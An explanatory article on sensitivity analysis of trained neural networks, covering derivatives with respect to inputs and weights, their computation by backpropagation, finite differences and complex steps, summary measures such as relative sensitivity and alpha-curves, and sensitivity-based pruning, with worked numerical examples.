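# Sensitivity analysis of trained neural networks: what derivatives with respect to inputs and weights show

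## How the derivatives of a trained network are computed

Sensitivity analysis of a neural network measures how much the network's output changes when one of its inputs or weights changes slightly. It uses partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the output changes with one quantity while the others stay fixed. For a network that predicts house prices from floor area and age, the partial derivative with respect to floor area is the extra predicted price per extra square metre, for a house of a particular area and age. The derivative is usually different for a larger or older house because the network is a nonlinear function.

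Researchers use these derivatives to rank a model's inputs and to find parts of a network that they can remove. Current software computes them in a single call, but researchers disagree about how much the derivatives reveal.

### Units, layers and training

A neural network is a function built from many smaller functions called units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. The units are arranged in layers, and the layers between the inputs and the output are called hidden layers. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes a software package for the multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network in which every unit passes its value to every unit in the next layer.

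A network's derivatives depend on the slopes of its activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and its slope at a weighted sum z is 1 − tanh²(z). This slope is 1 at z = 0, 0.42 at z = 1 and only 0.01 at z = 3, where the unit is saturated, meaning that it hardly responds to small changes in z. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has slope s(1 − s), where s is the function's value. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. The slope is undefined at exactly zero, so software substitutes a conventional value, usually 0.

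During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples, for instance by the squared difference. Sensitivity analysis normally starts after training, when the weights and biases are fixed.

### What to differentiate, and with respect to what

An analyst can differentiate a network's output with respect to an input, a weight or an internal value, such as the output of one hidden unit. The input derivative describes how the prediction depends on the data, and the weight derivative describes how it depends on one parameter. The derivative with respect to an internal value describes how the later layers respond to an earlier layer's output. Pizarroso and colleagues call the partial derivative of an output with respect to an input at one data point the "sensitivity",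 and the term also applies to weights and internal values.

The other choice is whether to differentiate the output or the loss, and the results can differ greatly. With squared loss (y − t)², where y is the output and t the correct answer, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss as 2(y − t) times the derivative of y. If the prediction is exactly right, the derivative of the loss is zero with respect to every input, including inputs that strongly affect the output. Only the loss derivative requires a known correct answer.

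The size of a sensitivity depends on the units used. For the same model, a derivative with respect to area is about eleven times as large per square metre as per square foot. For this reason, Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs first, and many analysts convert the derivative into a relative sensitivity, the percentage change in the output per one per cent change in the input.

### The chain rule, layer by layer

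Write x for the list of inputs and h for the list of values that a layer produces. Layer l takes the values of the layer before it, multiplies them by its table of weights W_l and adds its biases b_l. This gives the weighted sums z_l, and the activation function turns each sum into a value:

z_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l, and h_l = φ(z_l), starting from h_0 = x.

Now let the incoming values change by a small amount. The weighted sums change by W_l times that amount, exactly, because this step is linear. Each unit's value then changes by the slope of its activation function times the change in its sum. If D_l is a table with those slopes on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the whole layer multiplies a small change by D_l W_l. The next layer multiplies the result by its own pair, and so on up to the last layer, L. The derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs are therefore

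J = D_L W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D_1 W_1,

the form in which Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, write it. J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per input.

The weights in this product are the same for every input, so sensitivity varies between data points only because the activation slopes change. Biases do not appear in the product, but they affect the slopes by shifting the weighted sums. In a ReLU network, every slope is 0 or 1, so the Jacobian is constant within regions of input space and jumps at their borders.

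### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden tanh units and one output:

h1 = tanh(0.5 x1 + 0.25 x2)

h2 = tanh(x1 − 0.5 x2)

y = 2 h1 + h2 + 0.5

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 the hidden units have these values:

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Value | Slope | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 2 × 0.762 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.023. Each input reaches it by two paths, one through each hidden unit, and a path contributes the product of its weights and the slope it passes through:

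dy/dx1 = 2 × 0.420 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.420 + 1 = 1.420

dy/dx2 = 2 × 0.420 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = 0.210 − 0.5 = −0.290

A small rise in x1 therefore raises the output by 1.42 times as much. A small rise in x2 lowers the output, because the decrease through h2 is larger than the increase through h1. The value of h2 is zero here, so it contributes nothing to the output, but it accounts for most of the output's sensitivity to x1.

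We can check the first derivative by raising x1 from 1 to 1.01. The output rises by 0.01418 to 2.03737, close to the 0.01420 that the derivative predicts. The prediction is much less accurate for a large move. If x1 goes from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.049 rather than the predicted 1.420, because both tanh curves flatten over that range.

If the correct answer were t = 2, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to x1 at the original point would be only 0.066, because the prediction is already close to 2.

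### One backward pass

The order in which a computer multiplies the factors of the Jacobian greatly affects how much computation it needs. When the network has one output, the leftmost factor is a single row, and multiplying a row by a matrix gives another row. A program that starts at the output end therefore only has to multiply a row by a matrix at each layer, and never two large matrices.

In the example, the row starts as 1, the derivative of y with respect to itself. Multiplying by the output weights gives 2 and 1, the derivatives with respect to h1 and h2. Multiplying these by the slopes gives 0.840 and 1, the derivatives with respect to the two weighted sums. The first-layer weights then give 0.840 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.420 for x1 and 0.840 × 0.25 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.290 for x2. The same calculation has already produced the sensitivities to the hidden values. The sensitivity to a weight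 is the derivative with respect to the weighted sum that contains it, times the value that the weight multiplies.

This procedure is reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Backpropagation, the standard way to obtain gradients for training, is the same procedure with the loss in place of the output. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that its backward pass can also compute the derivatives with respect to the inputs. Forward mode, the alternative, starts from one input and follows the effect of changing it through to the outputs, so it needs a separate pass for every input. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing the full Jacobian for n inputs and m outputs takes as much computation as n × c evaluations of the function in forward mode and m × c in reverse mode, where c is always below 6 and typically 2 to 3.

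In their timings on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, reverse mode took about twice as long to compute all 50 derivatives as evaluating the formula itself. Forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and repeated small changes to the variables took 28.6 times as long. Reverse mode uses more memory, however, because the program has to keep the intermediate values of the forward run until the backward pass uses them. Its speed advantage also shrinks as the number of outputs grows. An image classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 backward passes for the complete Jacobian, so analysts usually compute derivatives only for the class they care about.

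Automatic differentiation works on numbers. It breaks the program into elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and the exponential, applies the known derivative rule for each, and combines the results by the chain rule. Symbolic differentiation produces a formula, which can grow exponentially for long computations. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, compares methods for computing the derivative of sin(x²) at x = 1.5. Automatic differentiation in PyTorch, a widely used library, gives −1.8845208682, which agrees with the symbolic formula in every digit shown. A small-step approximation gives −1.8845249974.

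"Exact" here means exact for the program as written, up to rounding. *Challenges in automatic differentiation and numerical integration in physics-informed neural networks modelling* (2024) warns that the numerical faults of ordinary code can reappear in its derivatives.

### Finite differences and their two errors

The check with x1 = 1.01 used the finite-difference method, which is to change the input by a step h, run the network again, and divide the change in output by h. The method requires no access to the weights, so it also works on a model that an analyst can only query, but its accuracy depends on the choice of h.

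A large step causes truncation error because the function curves over the step. With h = 0.01, the example gives 1.4183 instead of 1.4200. A central difference, which steps once in each direction and divides by 2h, cancels the largest part of this error and gives 1.41994.

A very small step h makes the estimate vulnerable to rounding error. *Second-order Neural Network Training Using Complex-step Directional Derivative* (2020) gives the relative rounding error of standard double-precision numbers as about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶. When h is tiny, the two outputs agree in nearly all their digits, so subtracting them leaves only the unreliable digits, and dividing by h magnifies the error. In the worked network, outputs near 2.02 can only differ by multiples of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so with h = 10⁻¹⁵ the estimate of dy/dx1 could be 1.33 or 1.78, but nothing in between.

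The total error falls and then rises again as the step h shrinks. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) plots this U-shaped curve for the exponential function. The step that gives the smallest error depends on the number format. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, derives a best step for first derivatives that is proportional to the cube root of the rounding error. That cube root is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in double precision and 0.004 in single precision. The best step also depends on the function's size and curvature, so it changes as training changes the network.

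Even with a perfect step size, finite differences would require too much computation for most networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so computing a one-sided difference for each takes 150,529 runs of the network, while reverse mode takes one run forward and one back. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) therefore gives two main uses for finite differences: differentiating functions that have few inputs and whose code is unavailable, and testing whether a gradient program is correct.

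### The complex step

A third method avoids the subtraction. The analyst replaces the input x with x + ih, where i is the square root of −1. For a smooth function the result is approximately f(x) + ih f′(x), so the derivative is the imaginary part of the output divided by h. In the worked network, x1 = 1 + ih makes h1 roughly 0.762 + 0.210ih and h2 roughly ih. The output is then 2.023 + 1.420ih, which gives a derivative of 1.420. Because the method doesn't subtract nearly equal numbers, h can be as small as the analyst likes.

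*Novel sensitivity method for evaluating the first derivative of the feed-forward neural network outputs* (Kiran and Naik, 2021) applied the complex-step method to trained networks. Kiran and Naik first differentiated a known formula with step sizes h from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁶. The error of the one-sided difference began to grow below h = 10⁻⁸ and that of the central difference below 10⁻⁵, while the complex-step error fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ and stayed there. They then trained a network with 100 hidden units on a one-variable function and compared the network's derivative, computed with h = 10⁻¹⁵, with the function's true derivative. The errors were 0.145 for the one-sided difference, 0.0022 for the central difference and 0.000029 for the complex step.

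The second comparison makes the complex step look better than it should, because the U-shaped curve shows that 10⁻¹⁵ is a poor step size for a finite difference. The remaining 0.000029 probably comes more from the network's imperfect fit to the function than from errors in differentiation.

The method avoids backpropagation, which Kiran and Naik consider its advantage, but it needs one run per input because it perturbs one input at a time. It also requires every operation in the network to be defined for complex numbers. Tanh is, but ReLU compares a number with zero, and a programmer has to decide what that means for a complex one. The method can also be used to check other code. *A Direct-adjoint Approach for Material Point Model Calibration with Application to Plasticity* (2025) uses it to verify automatic derivatives and finds that the discrepancy stops changing once the step is below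 about 10⁻⁶.

### Origins

The backward pass is older than its use in neural networks. Baydin and colleagues trace published descriptions to Linnainmaa in 1970 and Werbos in 1974, before Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation for training networks in 1986. In the early 1990s, researchers applied the same calculus to network inputs. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, derived first- and second-order sensitivities and compared them with the derivatives of the function that the network approximated. Fu and Chen (1993) derived the Jacobian for multilayer networks and used it to study generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete (1994) used sensitivities to find unnecessary inputs.

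In 1995, Dimopoulos and colleagues wanted to use sensitivity to choose between networks that fit the training data equally well. They reasoned that a network that has fitted noise will react too strongly to small changes in its inputs. They trained a small network 50 times from random starting weights on each of four tasks (two simple curves, each with and without noise) and compared sensitivity with error on fresh data. The correlation between the sum of squared first derivatives and this error ranged from 0.09 to 0.87, depending on the task. An index that combined first and second derivatives did better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.96, though they cautioned that they had run too few experiments to claim a general rule.

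## Relative sensitivity and summaries over a dataset

Dimopoulos and colleagues used sums of squared derivatives to compare whole networks trained on the same task. Comparing the inputs of one network is harder, because the inputs usually have different units. Suppose a network predicts a price of €340,000 for a 20-year-old house of 120 square metres, with derivatives of €1,920 per square metre and −€1,700 per year. The two derivatives are similar in size, but we can't judge from them whether area or age matters more, because square metres and years aren't comparable units. Recording age in decades, for example, would multiply its derivative by ten.

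### Removing the units

Relative sensitivity, the percentage change in the output per one per cent change in the input, is the derivative multiplied by the input's value and divided by the output's value:

relative sensitivity = (dy/dx)(x/y)

Economists call relative sensitivity "elasticity". Its units cancel, so the relative sensitivity to age is −0.10 whether age is measured in years or decades. For area it is 1,920 × 120 / 340,000 = 0.68, so a 1% increase in area raises the predicted price by about 0.68%.

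Standardised sensitivity is (dy/dx)(s_x/s_y), where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the input and the output in a dataset. It estimates how many standard deviations the output changes when the input rises by one standard deviation. Gradient times input is (dy/dx)x. It has the units of the output and estimates how much the output would fall if the input went to zero.

The network worked through by hand in the previous section outputs 2.023 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. To compute standardised sensitivities as well, suppose the standard deviations in the data are 0.5 for x1, 3 for x2 and 0.5 for the output.

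| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.420 | −0.290 |
| Relative sensitivity | 0.702 | −0.287 |
| Standardised sensitivity | 1.42 | −1.74 |
| Gradient times input | 1.420 | −0.580 |

The raw sensitivity to x1 is almost five times that to x2, but the relative sensitivity is only about two and a half times as large because the value of x2 is twice that of x1. The standardised sensitivity is larger for x2, because x2 varies six times as much as x1 in this imaginary dataset. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a 1% price rise needs the relative figure. The standardised figure is better for finding which input accounts for more of the differences between cases.

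Relative sensitivity describes the effect of a small change in an input, for which the derivative is accurate, as the earlier check with x1 = 1.01 showed. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting an input to zero, a much larger change, so the curvature of the network matters more. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 1.361, close to the estimate of 1.420, but setting x2 to zero raises it by only 0.163, compared with an estimate of 0.580.

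Names vary between papers. Huang, Wang and Liou (2013), in *Discovering Weighted Patterns in Intron Sequences Using Self-Adaptive Harmony Search*, use "relative sensitivity" for a different quantity. They raise and lower each input by a fixed proportion, add up the absolute changes in the output over the training set, and divide the total by that of the least sensitive input, which therefore always scores 1. Their score of 6.26 for the DNA pattern CAG means that the output changed 6.26 times as much as it did for the weakest pattern in the same group. It is not a percentage. If one input barely affected the output, the divisor would be close to zero and all the other scores would be very large.

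### Where relative sensitivity fails

Relative sensitivity is zero whenever the input is zero, however steep the function is there. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, the worked network has a derivative of 1.206 with respect to x1, but its relative sensitivity to x1 is 0 because a one per cent change in 0 is no change. Gradient times input is also zero when the input is zero. The problem is common with inputs that take only the values 0 and 1. If an input records whether a house has a garage, for example, the relative sensitivity to it is zero for every house without one.

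An output close to zero causes the opposite problem. If x2 stays at 2 and x1 is −0.5, the output is 0.085 and the relative sensitivity to x1 is −6.6. At x1 = −0.6, the output is −0.027 and the relative sensitivity is +24.8. The derivative changes only slightly, from 1.121 to 1.112, but the output crosses zero. Negative values also make the percentages confusing, since a one per cent "increase" in −0.5 lowers it to −0.505.

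Relative sensitivity also depends on where the scale starts. If a network's output is 100 at 10 °C and rises by 2 per degree, its relative sensitivity to temperature is 2 × 10 / 100 = 0.2. In kelvin, the slope is the same but the same temperature is 283.15, so the relative sensitivity is 5.66. In Fahrenheit, it is 0.56.

Percentage changes therefore make sense only for quantities whose zero means "none", such as mass, price or duration. Temperature in kelvin qualifies, but one per cent of 283 K is almost three degrees, which may not be the change the analyst intended. Calendar years and most psychological test scores don't qualify. The same condition applies to percentage changes in the output.

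Standardised sensitivity avoids these faults because moving the zero point does not change a standard deviation. Its weakness is that it depends on the sample. Even at the same data point, a network that predicts electricity demand will generally have a different standardised sensitivity to temperature in data from a whole year than in data from July.

### Networks trained on standardised data

Analysts usually rescale the data before training. A common choice is to subtract the average m and divide by the standard deviation s:

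u = (x − m_x)/s_x, and v = (y − m_y)/s_y

Backpropagation through the trained network then gives dv/du. By the chain rule, the derivative in raw units is

dy/dx = (s_y/s_x)(dv/du),

and only then should the analyst multiply by the raw x and divide by the raw y.

Suppose the houses in the training data have an average area of 100 square metres with a standard deviation of 25, and an average price of €300,000 with a standard deviation of €80,000. The 120-square-metre house has u = 0.8, and its predicted price of €340,000 corresponds to v = 0.5. If the software returns dv/du = 0.6, the raw derivative is 0.6 × 80,000 / 25 = €1,920 per square metre. This gives the relative sensitivity of 0.68 found above.

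Computing relative sensitivity as (dv/du)(u/v) is wrong for standardised data, where zero stands for the average. Here it gives an incorrect value of 0.96. It would also give a relative sensitivity of 0 for a house of exactly average area, and divide by zero for a house of exactly average predicted price.

The derivative dv/du is already the standardised sensitivity, so an analyst who wants that measure doesn't need to convert it. If the data were scaled by their range, from minimum to maximum, the conversion uses the two ranges instead of the two standard deviations. When a network predicts the logarithm of price from raw area, its derivative is (dy/dx)/y, and multiplying by x gives the relative sensitivity. If the area is also a logarithm, the derivative is the relative sensitivity and needs no conversion.

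### Averaging relative sensitivities

So far each number has belonged to one data point. To describe a whole dataset, an analyst has to combine thousands of them, and the order of the operations affects the result. Take a simple linear model in which a house costs €50,000 plus €2,000 per square metre:

| House | Area (m²) | Price | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 | €100,000 | 0.50 |
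| Large | 175 | €400,000 | 0.875 |
| Average of the two | 100 | €250,000 | 0.80 |

The average of the two relative sensitivities is 0.69, but the relative sensitivity at the average house is 0.80. They differ because x/y is a ratio, and the average of two ratios is generally different from the ratio of two averages.

The 0.69 figure gives both houses equal weight. The 0.80 figure is also the percentage by which the combined price of the two houses would rise if both grew by 1%, because the expensive house counts for more in the total. These two ways of reaching 0.80 agree because the model is linear, and in a nonlinear network all three calculations can give different answers. The average case may also never occur, such as a house with 0.6 of a garage. Elasticities from travel-choice networks involve the same choice between calculations.

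*Analysis of the fiber laydown quality in spunbond processes with simulation experiments* (2019) studies a factory process that lays polymer filaments on a conveyor belt to make fabric. It defines "average elasticity" as the mean of |dy/dx| × |x/y| over cases, which requires every output to be nonzero. The average elasticity of the fibre's spread along the belt was 0.136 with respect to line density (the filament's mass per unit length) and 0.029 with respect to stiffness.

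The study concludes from plots of the raw derivatives that the process settings have little effect compared with the material. Rescaling the derivatives to elasticities gave a different result for the spread across the belt, where air speed had an average elasticity of 0.134, more than twice the 0.061 of line density.

Each hidden unit in this network receives only one input, so the derivative with respect to stiffness depends only on stiffness and forms a simple curve. The curve crosses zero, so increasing stiffness widens the spread along the belt when stiffness is low and narrows it when stiffness is high. Averaging absolute values also hides this reversal, and the study concludes that average elasticity is unsuitable for this input.

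### Mean, standard deviation and root mean square

When derivatives keep their signs, positive and negative values cancel in the mean. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore report the mean, standard deviation and root-mean-square of the raw derivatives in NeuralSens. The root-mean-square sensitivity is the square root of the average squared derivative. The NeuralSens article calls it "mean squared sensitivity", although the formula includes the root. The square of the root-mean-square sensitivity equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, apart from a small correction for sample size.

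They demonstrate the three on simulated data with a known formula,

Y = X1² − 0.5 X2 + 0.1ε,

where ε is random noise. Each input comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the raw derivatives are comparable. A third input, X3, goes into the network but has no effect on Y. The true derivatives are 2X1, −0.5 and 0. (The article's text gives 1,500 cases, but its printout gives 2,000, and the printed figures fit only the larger number.) A network with ten hidden units produced these results:

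| Input | True mean | Reported mean | True standard deviation | Reported standard deviation | Reported root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | −0.005 | 2 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.5 | −0.486 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | 0 | −0.003 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X1 is the most influential input, but its mean sensitivity is close to zero, like that of X3, so an analyst who looked only at the means would discard both. The mean is small because raising X1 lowers Y in the half of the cases where X1 is negative and raises Y in the other half. The standard deviation and the root-mean-square both show the effect.

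The same cancellation can occur in real data. Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a network on almost five years of daily electricity demand in Madrid. The network's sensitivity to temperature was negative in winter, when colder weather means more heating, and positive in summer, when hotter weather means more air conditioning. Their plot of the derivative against the date shows this reversal.

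In the simulated example, the summaries are more accurate than the individual derivatives. The mean derivative for X2 is within 3% of the true value of −0.5, but the article gives derivatives of −0.446 and −0.355 for the first two cases, and the second is 29% too small in magnitude. These errors partly cancel in the mean, but they give X2 a standard deviation of 0.067 instead of zero. When Pizarroso and colleagues retrained networks from other starting weights, the summaries barely changed as long as the networks had enough hidden units.

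By their rules for reading the table, an input is irrelevant if its mean and standard deviation are both near zero. A mean clearly different from zero with a standard deviation near zero indicates a linear effect, and a large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear one. They admit that it is hard to say how close to zero is close enough. Someone who didn't know the formula would have to decide whether 0.067 and 0.030 are real effects or errors of fit.

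A large standard deviation of the derivative can also come from an interaction between inputs, rather than from a nonlinear effect of one input alone. If Y = X1 × X2, the derivative with respect to X1 is X2, which varies from case to case. The standard deviation is then large, although Y is a straight-line function of X1 for any fixed X2.

### Shares of the squared total

The partial-derivatives method, or PaD, turns squared derivatives into percentages. Tisa, Davoody and colleagues (2015), in *Degradation and Mineralization of Phenol Compounds with Goethite Catalyst and Mineralization Prediction*, give the formula. For each input, the analyst adds up the squared derivatives over all cases, then divides by the total for all inputs:

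share of input i = SSD_i / (SSD_1 + SSD_2 + …), where SSD_i is the sum of (dy/dx_i)² over the cases.

In the simulated example, this gives shares of 94.0% for X1, 6.0% for X2 and 0.02% for X3. Because the sensitivities are squared, X1's share is almost sixteen times X2's, although its root-mean-square sensitivity is about four times as large.

Squaring also makes the choice of units more important. If X2 were measured in a unit ten times as large, its derivatives would be ten times as large and its sum of squares a hundred times as large. Its share would rise from 6% to 86%, even though the relationship had not changed.

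Tisa and colleagues applied PaD to networks that predict how well a chemical treatment removes phenol from water. Of the five inputs, hydrogen peroxide ranked first and the initial phenol concentration last. The inputs were three concentrations in milligrams per litre, one in grams per litre and a time in minutes. The PaD formula doesn't correct for units, so a ranking like this is meaningful only if the inputs were put on a common scale before differentiation. Without that step, recording the catalyst in milligrams instead of grams would divide its sum of squared derivatives by a million.

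The shares also do not measure how strongly the output responds overall, because they add up to 100% even for a network whose output is almost flat.

### Alpha-curves

A single average can also miss an input that matters in only a few cases. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, replace it with a family of averages. For derivatives d_1 to d_N of one input over N cases, the average of order α is

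M_α = ((|d_1|^α + … + |d_N|^α)/N)^(1/α), for α from 1 upwards.

At α = 1, M_α is the mean absolute derivative, and at α = 2 it is the root-mean-square sensitivity. As α grows, the largest derivatives get more weight, and M_α approaches the largest absolute derivative. The alpha-curve plots M_α against α, usually from 1 to 16, with the maximum added at the end.

This family of summaries comes from asking how large the combined change in the output can be when an analyst changes one input slightly across the dataset. If the input can change by the same small amount in each case and the analyst adds up the absolute changes in output, the answer is proportional to the mean absolute derivative. If the analyst instead takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the answer is proportional to the root-mean-square derivative. If all the cases share a fixed total amount of input change,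 the effect is largest when the whole amount is applied to the most sensitive case, so the answer is proportional to the maximum absolute derivative.

The curve never falls as α rises. For Y = X1² − 0.5 X2, the exact curve for X2 is flat at 0.5. For X1 it climbs from 1.60 at α = 1 to 2 at α = 2 and 4.96 at α = 16, because the derivative 2X1 is small in most cases and large in a few. According to Pizarroso and colleagues, an analyst can safely remove an input whose curve stays close to zero. A flat curve above zero, which they read as a linear effect, can also come from a nonlinear one because the curve uses absolute values. For example, a V-shaped response with slopes of −1 and +1 gives a flat curve if no data point falls in the bend. The standard deviation of the signed derivatives would reveal the change in slope.

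Their main demonstration uses 50,000 simulated cases of

Y = X1² + 2 X2 + 0.1 ∛X3,

with the derivatives taken from the formula itself instead of a trained network. On average the derivative with respect to X3 is tiny, about 0.08 against 2 for X2. Close to X3 = 0, however, the cube root is extremely steep, and the alpha-curve for X3 rises sharply above α = 4. Pizarroso and colleagues point out that the usual summaries would treat X3 as almost irrelevant, and conclude that small changes in X3 near zero cause large changes in Y.

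This conclusion is too strong. The derivative with respect to X3 exceeds 2 only when X3 lies within about 0.002 of zero, which happens in roughly one case in 600. Moving X3 across that entire strip changes Y by 0.026, about 1% of Y's standard deviation. The maximum in this example would also tend to rise with sample size, because the slope of a cube root is infinite at zero and a larger sample usually contains a case closer to zero. The theorem behind the curves assumes a smooth function, and the cube root isn't smooth at zero.

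A trained network with smooth activation functions has finite slopes, but the right-hand end of its curve may still depend on a few cases. In a network trained on Californian house prices, longitude had the higher average sensitivity, but latitude had the higher maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that a small move in latitude may separate seafront blocks from cheaper ones. Their price map makes this plausible but doesn't identify the cases that produced the maximum.

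They acknowledge that outliers can distort the curve at high α, and that a steep rise may come from an interaction between inputs as well as from one input's own curvature. An analyst who sees such a rise can find the cases responsible, change the input in those cases by a realistic amount, and rerun the network to see how far the output moves.

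## Sensitivity to weights

Analysts can apply the same measures to a weight as to an input. The sensitivity to a weight w is dy/dw, and the relative sensitivity is w(dy/dw)/y. In the worked network at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the backward pass gives these figures:

| Weight | Value | dy/dw | w(dy/dw) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.420 | 0.208 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.25 | 1.680 | 0.420 | 0.208 |
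| x1 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.494 |
| x2 to h2 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | −0.494 |
| h1 to output | 2 | 0.762 | 1.523 | 0.753 |
| h2 to output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with inputs, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to a weight is 2(y − t) times the derivative of the output. The product w(dy/dw), like gradient times input, estimates how much setting the weight to zero would lower the output. The estimate is exact for the two output weights because the output is linear in them. For the weight from x1 to h2, the estimate is 1 but the true fall is 0.762, because tanh flattens as the weight approaches zero.

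### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Raw weight derivatives are a poor basis for comparing weights, because two networks that compute the same function can have different derivatives. For a ReLU unit with weighted sum z, multiplying the incoming weights and bias by any positive number c changes the sum to cz. Since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), the unit's value is also multiplied by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

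Let w be one of the incoming weights and w′ = cw its new value. A change in w′ now has to be c times as large to have the same effect on the output, so dy/dw′ = (dy/dw)/c. Therefore

w′(dy/dw′) = cw × (dy/dw)/c = w(dy/dw).

An outgoing weight becomes c times smaller and its derivative c times larger, so its product doesn't change either.

Suppose a single ReLU unit receives an input of 2 through a weight of 0.5 and passes its value to the output through a weight of 4. The output is 4, and its derivatives are 8 for the incoming weight and 1 for the outgoing one. Multiplying the incoming weight by c = 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by c changes the weights to 5 and 0.4 and the derivatives to 0.8 and 10. The function is the same, but the incoming weight now has the smaller derivative. Ranking the weights by size is unreliable too, because that order also reverses. The product w(dy/dw) is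 4 for both weights, before and after the rescaling. The same rescaling would change the function of a tanh unit, because tanh(cz) is not generally equal to c tanh(z).

### From weights back to inputs

Another property holds for any activation function. Write δ_j for the derivative of the output with respect to the weighted sum of first-layer unit j, and w_ji for the weight from input i to that unit. The chain rule gives

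dy/dx_i = δ_1 w_1i + δ_2 w_2i + …, and dy/dw_ji = δ_j x_i.

Multiplying the left-hand equation by x_i and the right-hand one by w_ji produces the same terms, x_i δ_j w_ji, so

x_i(dy/dx_i) = the sum of w_ji(dy/dw_ji) over all the weights that leave input i.

This holds because the network uses an input only after multiplying it by these weights, so raising the input by 1% has the same effect as raising all of them by 1%. Dividing by y turns both sides into relative sensitivities. For x1 in the worked network, the relative sensitivities to the weights add up to 0.208 + 0.494 = 0.702, the figure from the previous section. For x2, they add up to 0.208 − 0.494, which is −0.287 when calculated from the unrounded values.

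The weight figures contain more detail than the input figure. The relative sensitivity to x2 is modest because its path through h1 partly cancels a larger, opposite path through h2, not because either path is weak.

### A weight with zero sensitivity

The weight from h2 to the output has a sensitivity of zero because h2 is 0 at this input. An analyst who removed the weights with the lowest scores would start with this one. Removing it leaves the output at this input at 2.023, but lowers the slope with respect to x1 from 1.42 to 0.42, because h2 contributes 1.0 of that slope. If x1 then goes from 1 to 2, the output rises by 0.287 instead of 1.049.

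The sensitivity to an outgoing weight depends on the unit's value, while the sensitivity to an input depends on the unit's slope. For a tanh unit, the slope is steepest when the value is zero and flattens as the value moves away from zero towards saturation.

Scoring the weight over many inputs solves this problem. Averaging the absolute values or squares of the scores keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, as it does with scores for inputs. If the average over the whole dataset is still near zero, h2 is near zero for nearly all the data and the weight is dispensable on that dataset.

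### Pruning a trained network

Most of the evidence on weight sensitivities comes from pruning, the removal of weights or units to make a network smaller. Researchers who prune usually differentiate the loss instead of the output, because they want to keep the network accurate. But after training, the derivative of the average loss with respect to every weight is close to zero, because training adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling.

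Removing a weight can increase the average loss even when the derivative of that loss with respect to the weight is zero. For example, suppose a model predicts wx, where w is its only weight, and the data are two cases with x = 1 and correct answers 1 and 3. The average squared loss is lowest at w = 2, where the two cases' loss derivatives with respect to w are 2 and −2, which average to zero. Removing the weight, by setting w to 0, would raise the average loss from 1 to 5.

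The pruning literature contains several ways around this. Mozer and Smolensky changed the loss in *Skeletonization*, one of the earliest pruning papers. They wanted to know how much a network's error E would grow without a given unit, but measuring this directly takes a pass through the training data for every unit. They instead introduced a coefficient α that multiplies the unit's value and equals 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is removed. The effect of removal is then estimated by −dE/dα, which equals −Σ w(dE/dw) over the unit's outgoing weights w.

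Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks with squared error but computed relevance with the absolute error |t − y|, whose derivative doesn't shrink as the prediction improves. In one of their tests, a small network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four of its inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the general rule and the other learned the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible cases. Averaged over 100 training runs, the absolute error gave relevances of 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Squared error gave 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit higher. The network learned the exception last, so its error on that case was still the largest and dominated the derivative.

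Removing the least relevant units worked well on their small problems. In one task, which had seven input features but could be solved with two, the method cut the inputs down to a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Random removal would be expected to do so in 9.5% of runs. In another task, they trained networks with eight hidden units and trimmed them to four, retraining after each cut. All of these networks solved the task, while 17% of the networks that started with four hidden units failed.

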